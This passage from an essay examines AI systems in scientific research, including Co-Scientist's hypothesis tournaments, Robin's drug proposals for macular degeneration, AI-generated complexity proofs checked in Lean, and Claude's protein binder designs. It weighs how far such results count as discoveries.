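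| agentic scientific system | plans and carries out research in many steps on a computer | The AI Scientist (2024), which ran computing experiments and wrote papers about them |
| self-driving laboratory | chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain | Eve |
| AI Scientist | forms hypotheses, tests them and revises them in light of the results | Adam |

King's own first robot is the model for the last class, so he has a stake in the definition. The classes also overlap, but they distinguish between kinds of work that are all called "autonomous". AlphaFold 2 has given biologists more than 200 million predicted protein structures, but King doesn't count it as an AI Scientist. People chose its problem, its training data and its measure of success.

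In computer science, an AI system can cover every stage of research without a laboratory, because the experiments are programs. *The more you automate, the less you see* (2026) lists seven systems built on language models, and only the first version of The AI Scientist, which works in computer science, covers all four stages from hypothesis to peer review. In biology, the best-known systems propose ideas and people test them.

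### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

Google built Co-Scientist on its language model Gemini. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a team of agents with separate jobs:

1. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by writing out debates between imagined experts.
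2. Another reviews each hypothesis for errors and checks whether someone has already published it.
3. A third compares the hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time.
4. A fourth rewrites or combines the best ones, and the new versions join the competition.
5. A fifth looks for criticisms that keep coming up, and the system adds them to the other agents' instructions.

The third agent keeps score with Elo ratings, which chess players use. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypothesis A has rating a and B has rating b, the formula gives A a chance of winning of

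1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A hypothesis gains more points for a less likely win. The maximum gain from one match is typically 32 points. Two new hypotheses both start at 1,200 and have even chances, so the winner gains 16 points and rises to 1,216. A hypothesis rated 1,200 has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1,400, so it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, if it wins.

Co-Scientist ranks its candidates in a tournament where a language model picks the winners, rather than fixed rules as in chess. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that tournaments of this kind reduce to "one model grading another". DENDRAL ranked its candidates too, but it compared each one with a measured spectrum, so a wrong structure could fail to match. Co-Scientist's agents can look up old results, but the tournament adds no new measurement.

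Gottweis and colleagues found that, across 203 research goals, an automated judge rated Co-Scientist's ideas higher the longer the system worked. In a smaller check on 11 goals, experts ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but its lead over a typical rival was small, since the average across all four systems has to be 2.5. The experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The team used Gemini 2.0, which is old by now, and expects newer models to do better.

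### What the laboratory confirmed

The team's main test was on acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat it, and cancer specialists chose five of its thirty top-ranked suggestions. Three of the five killed leukaemia cells or slowed their growth in the laboratory. The most potent, binimetinib, is approved for melanoma, but it had done little for patients with relapsed leukaemia in an earlier trial. Co-Scientist suggested trying it at the start of treatment instead.

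The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table gives the concentration that halved growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
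| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |
| TK6, not leukaemia | 180 |

A useful drug has to harm the cancer at doses that spare other cells. KIRA6 did this for KG-1a, affecting it at an eighteenth of the dose that affected TK6. NOMO-1 was only slightly more sensitive than TK6, and the other two cell lines took about five and ten times the TK6 dose. The result is promising for one subtype of the disease and discouraging for two. Co-Scientist's own review noted that researchers had already explored the protein KIRA6 blocks as a target in leukaemia, and rated the idea moderately novel.

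The second test concerned liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tried drugs on small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the three drugs Co-Scientist picked worked, and neither of the two Peltz picked did. If two of the five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system chooses better than an expert.

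Critics also doubted that the idea was new. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a *New Scientist* article, quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics, who objected that all the drugs were "well established to be antifibrotic". Google DeepMind (2026) replies in effect that one of them had appeared in only a handful of papers on liver fibrosis. Both can be right, because a few papers are enough to show that someone had the idea first, but finding them among thousands can still help a scientist decide what to test.

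### An answer that a laboratory already had

The third test used a question whose answer Co-Scientist's users already knew. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Some of them travel inside the shells of phages. One kind makes its own shells and is found in many species of bacteria. This was puzzling because a phage's tail lets it enter only a narrow range of bacteria.

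Penadés's group had found that these shells can attach to the tails of different phages. Before publishing this, the group gave Co-Scientist some background and asked it to explain the wide spread. Two days later the system returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first was that the shells use tails from diverse phages.

The group had published a paper in 2023 on how this family of DNA "steals bacteriophage tails", and Co-Scientist had access to it. The researchers thought then that the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later learned that the shells also pick up loose tails outside cells. The *New Scientist* article suggests that the system may have missed the apparent limit that had held the researchers back. Penadés said that everything was already published "in different bits" and that the system put it together.

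This is the kind of discovery Swanson made, except that a program joined the findings. It is a better test than BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's law, because nobody had published the answer, and Penadés reported that other AI systems failed on the same question. But comparing the system's two days with the researchers' decade, as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* invites readers to do, is unfair to the researchers, because their decade included the 2023 paper that the system relied on and the experiments that showed the explanation was true. They also knew that the question had an answer worth looking for.

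### Robin and the drug for a failing eye

Robin, built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the experiments and uses the results to choose the next ones. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In this disease, a layer of cells behind the retina gets worse at clearing away debris.

People gave Robin the name of the disease. Its agents read 151 papers, proposed ten possible mechanisms with a laboratory test for each, and ranked them by having a language model compare them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to make the cells clear debris faster. The agents then read about 400 more papers, proposed 30 drugs, and ranked those the same way.

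The team tested the top five suggestions. Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, helped the cells take up more material. Robin proposed measuring which genes the drug switched on, and its analysis found that ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, was three times as active as usual. The team also tested ten drugs from a second list Robin proposed. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

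The size of the effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis agent found that ripasudil increased the uptake 7.5 times, while a person's analysis of the experiment found 1.75 times. Such analyses depend on decisions about which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that the agent needs careful instructions from experts. This is a weakness in a system that chooses its next experiment based on its own analysis of the last one, as the A-Lab's trouble with X-ray patterns also showed.

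Most of the idea was already in the literature. Earlier work had shown that Y-27632 helps these cells clear debris, and Robin's search had found a paper on it. Other researchers had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of macular degeneration, in which blood vessels grow where they should not. The only thing Ghareeb and colleagues claim as new is using these drugs to treat the dry form by helping cells clear debris. Some people online called this obvious in retrospect. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the team itself conceded it was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016.

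The claims also became more modest between the 2025 preprint and the *Nature* version. The preprint claimed "a novel treatment" and the automation of the key intellectual steps of science. The *Nature* abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates" and to automating hypothesis generation and data analysis. The later wording is more accurate, since nobody has shown that either drug helps a patient's eyes.

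The *Nature* version also adds a more original result. Robin proposed KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues write in the post *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025, updated 2026) that they know of no earlier proposal to use this mechanism against the disease. They also describe the project's intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". That goes too far, because people chose the disease, wrote the instructions for the analysis, and gave the cells fluorescent beads to clear, which were easier to get than the material Robin had proposed.

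### Proofs that nobody had found

Testing a biological hypothesis takes slow experiments, but a proof can be checked without them. In October 2026 AI refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for decades.

The first problem, called 3SUM, is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −8, −3, 1, 2, 7 does, because −8 + 1 + 7 = 0. Trying every set of three takes about n³/6 steps. A faster method sorts the list and then, for each number, works inwards from both ends, looking for two others that cancel it. This takes about n² steps. The second problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of places in a network of n places. The standard method takes about n³ steps.

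Computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3. Many results rest on this assumption, showing that if 3SUM is this hard, then so is some other problem. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

The new exponent makes almost no difference to speed. For a billion numbers, it would save less than 2% of the steps, even with no extra overhead. But the assumptions are false, so the results that depended on them are no longer supported. Vassilevska Williams explained in an October 2026 note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that the two authors simplified and strengthened it.

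A second result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This problem had been open since the late 1970s. It asks, roughly, whether some quantities with short definitions are impossible to calculate in a reasonable number of steps. The standard example compares two ways to get a number from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d),

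- the determinant is ad − bc
- the permanent is ad + bc.

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of products that take one entry from each row and column. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant can be computed faster because subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change it, and a few thousand steps of this kind turn most of the table into zeros. These subtractions can change the permanent. For example, the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) have determinant −2 and permanent 10. Subtracting three times the first row from the second gives (1, 2) and (0, −2), which leaves the determinant at −2 but changes the permanent to −2.

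That rules out only one shortcut. The new proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the table's size, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

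Both companies supplied versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step against the rules of logic. This check settles whether the argument is correct, which no tournament between language models could do. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, but reading a statement is far easier than checking a long proof. AM had no such check on the patterns it found.

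People posed all of these questions and supplied the definitions. In mathematics this has never counted against the person who finds the answer. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem in the 1630s, and Andrew Wiles still gets the credit for proving it in the 1990s. It also doesn't matter that a theorem is already implicit in the axioms, since that is true of every theorem. By the standards mathematicians apply to one another, these proofs are discoveries made by the AI models.

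### Designing proteins that stick

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many cancer drugs do. In 2026 Anthropic had its Claude models design binders, and the testing company Adaptyv made and measured them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, people chose the targets and wrote a long prompt, and Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran existing open-source design programs, and selected the best candidates. In one arrangement, Claude could use up to 2,500 hours of computing on a powerful chip for each target. In another, it could use up to 12,500 hours in a single 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running at once.

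Adaptyv reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) bound their targets and that Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10 to 15% in the field. Results varied a great deal between targets.

| Target | Claude's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 80% of designs bound | 38.3% in a competition between protein designers |
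| RBX1 | 40% for one model; best binder 3.9 nanomolar | 3.7% in the competition; best binder 25.7 |
| 15-PGDH | best binder 33.4 nanomolar | 1,700 for the competition's best |
| Nipah virus protein | did not beat the best competition entry | |
| maltose-binding protein | none of 90 designs confirmed | |

A lower nanomolar figure means tighter binding, so Claude's best binder for 15-PGDH held on about fifty times as tightly as the competition's. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the competitors entered earlier and may have had less computing power. Anthropic could not explain why the weaker of the two Claude models designed good binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while the stronger one failed.

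OpenAI took a different approach, using general-purpose models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed that these models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, although specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). The companies used different targets and methods, so comparing 11% with 27% doesn't show which model designs proteins better.

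A new binder is more an invention than a discovery, though its binding is a new fact about the world. The range of possible answers is fixed, as it was for DENDRAL, but it is far too large to list. With 20 kinds of amino acid to choose from, a protein 80 amino acids long has 20⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, possible sequences. Claude and the design programs added a way to find good ones. Like Eve's best compound, each success applies to one target and doesn't explain much about others.

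Neither result shows that the protein would work as a medicine. Adaptyv lists the later steps, including tests in living cells, in models of organs and in patients. Its experiment with Claude was also an open loop, since Claude did not see the results or design a second batch.

### Where the systems are still weak

Current models do worse in the many areas of research where results can't be checked as a proof can, or tested in a laboratory as a binder can. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

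In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are weaknesses in judgement, not in knowledge. A plausible reason they did not prevent the proof of VP ≠ VNP is that a system working on a proof can find out that an attempt has failed and try again thousands of times. A model writing a report gets no such feedback when the report is dull or when the finding it ranked second should have come first.

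Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the judges in idea tournaments share this preference, it weakens one of Co-Scientist's results, that its hypotheses came to outrank the best guesses of human experts. This is only a reason for suspicion, because the two studies used different models. Epoch's tasks were also about the AI industry, and a test on laboratory science might turn out differently.

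The other weakness is the limited capacity to test hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

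These are scientists' own estimates, and they can't show that AI caused the backlog. But the result is what one would expect when generating ideas speeds up more than testing them. A laboratory that has ten ideas a month and can test eight adds two to its backlog each month. If AI doubles its ideas to twenty and raises its tests to ten, the backlog grows by ten each month. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. So a system that produces more hypotheses adds little unless it also helps people choose which ones to test, and that depends on the ranking methods that are hardest to trust.

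### An instrument or a discoverer?

Some researchers put AI in the same category as the microscope. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay about research at Google DeepMind, Kohli calls AI "our newest instrument" and a lens on reality. Kohli also anticipates agents that produce their own hypotheses, but the comparison fits such agents less well. Robin proposed the drugs to test, the agents in the ART search chose what to look at, and Anthropic's model wrote the argument about 3SUM.

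The comparison with a microscope works better for responsibility, because neither a microscope nor Co-Scientist can answer for a mistake. A person has to correct the paper, as the A-Lab's makers had to. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to explore and optimise, while people remain central to choosing problems, judging results and being accountable for them. According to Nature Asia, the makers of Co-Scientist and Robin also say that a scientist will always be in the loop.

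Others are willing to credit AI systems with discoveries. FutureHouse described ripasudil as its "first AI-generated discovery". King thinks machines will make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which the Nobel Turing Challenge aims to achieve by 2050, and he considers progress "ahead of schedule". The proofs support him more than the drugs do, since nobody can object that the answers to the open problems were already in the literature.

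Hosseini (2026), in the newspaper commentary *Does science need autonomous AI?*, argues that science doesn't need autonomous AI at all. He writes that people who claim savings often leave out the cost of development, environmental damage and human checking. On climate change, he points out that people already know enough to act but lack the policies. He would have AI check and strengthen research that people do, which he calls putting "AI in the loop".

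His point about climate change is a good one, but some problems are held up by a lack of discoveries rather than a lack of policy. Nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and patients with dry macular degeneration have few treatments. His worry about checking is better supported, including by figures from the survey of scientists. Lean is the kind of tool he wants, and it also makes autonomous work in mathematics easy to trust, so such tools and autonomous work are less opposed than he suggests.

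The physicist Sara Walker doubts that completing a list of steps is enough to make something science. *The Death Of The Scientist* (Walker, 2025) cites the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who denied that there is one scientific method, and notes that scientists have often worked out their methods after making their discoveries. On this view, a system could carry out every step in King's definition and still miss something. Walker's example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's final shape without explaining the physics of how it folds. This limit applies to AlphaFold but not to all AI systems, since a proof gives the reasons for its conclusion.

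### General relativity from what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. According to *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal (October 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He intends this as a test of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

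The year is well chosen. By 1911 physicists had Einstein's theory of special relativity, published in 1905, and his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but nobody had yet described gravity as the curvature of space and time.

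To succeed, the system would have to change the representation of the problem, which is what BACON's critics said a program had left to people. The test also removes the worry that a language model is repeating an answer from its training. And the system could check its theory without any later data. General relativity predicts that an orbit turns by an extra

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

radians each time round, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance (half the long axis of its orbit) and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this is 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury goes round about 415 times in a century, which adds up to 43 arcseconds. Gunnar Nordström's rival theory, from 1913, predicts about 7 arcseconds in the wrong direction.

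The test could fairly ask for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity, because physicists were already looking for one, but asking for a theory in which space is curved would give away the main idea. The trainers would also have to keep later editions and footnotes out of the training data, and avoid passing on what they know when they correct the system's answers. If they ran the system ten thousand times and picked the run that matched Einstein, they would be choosing the theory themselves. The system should have to commit to one theory and give its reasons before anyone compares it with the textbook.

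Failing this test would not show that a system can't make discoveries, because it could fail and still prove important theorems. It might fail because it had too little to learn from, since people wrote far less before 1911 than modern systems train on. Nearly every physicist of the time would have failed too. Einstein took eight years from his first idea and needed his friend Marcel Grossmann's help with the mathematics.

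A success would not be a discovery either, because physicists have had the theory since 1915. It would be strong evidence that the system could find a new theory of the same depth. It would not show whether the system could choose a problem worth eight years of work, because Hassabis would have chosen the problem. The obvious next problem is to find a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. Nobody knows the answer, so physicists would have to test any proposed theory with experiments and observations.
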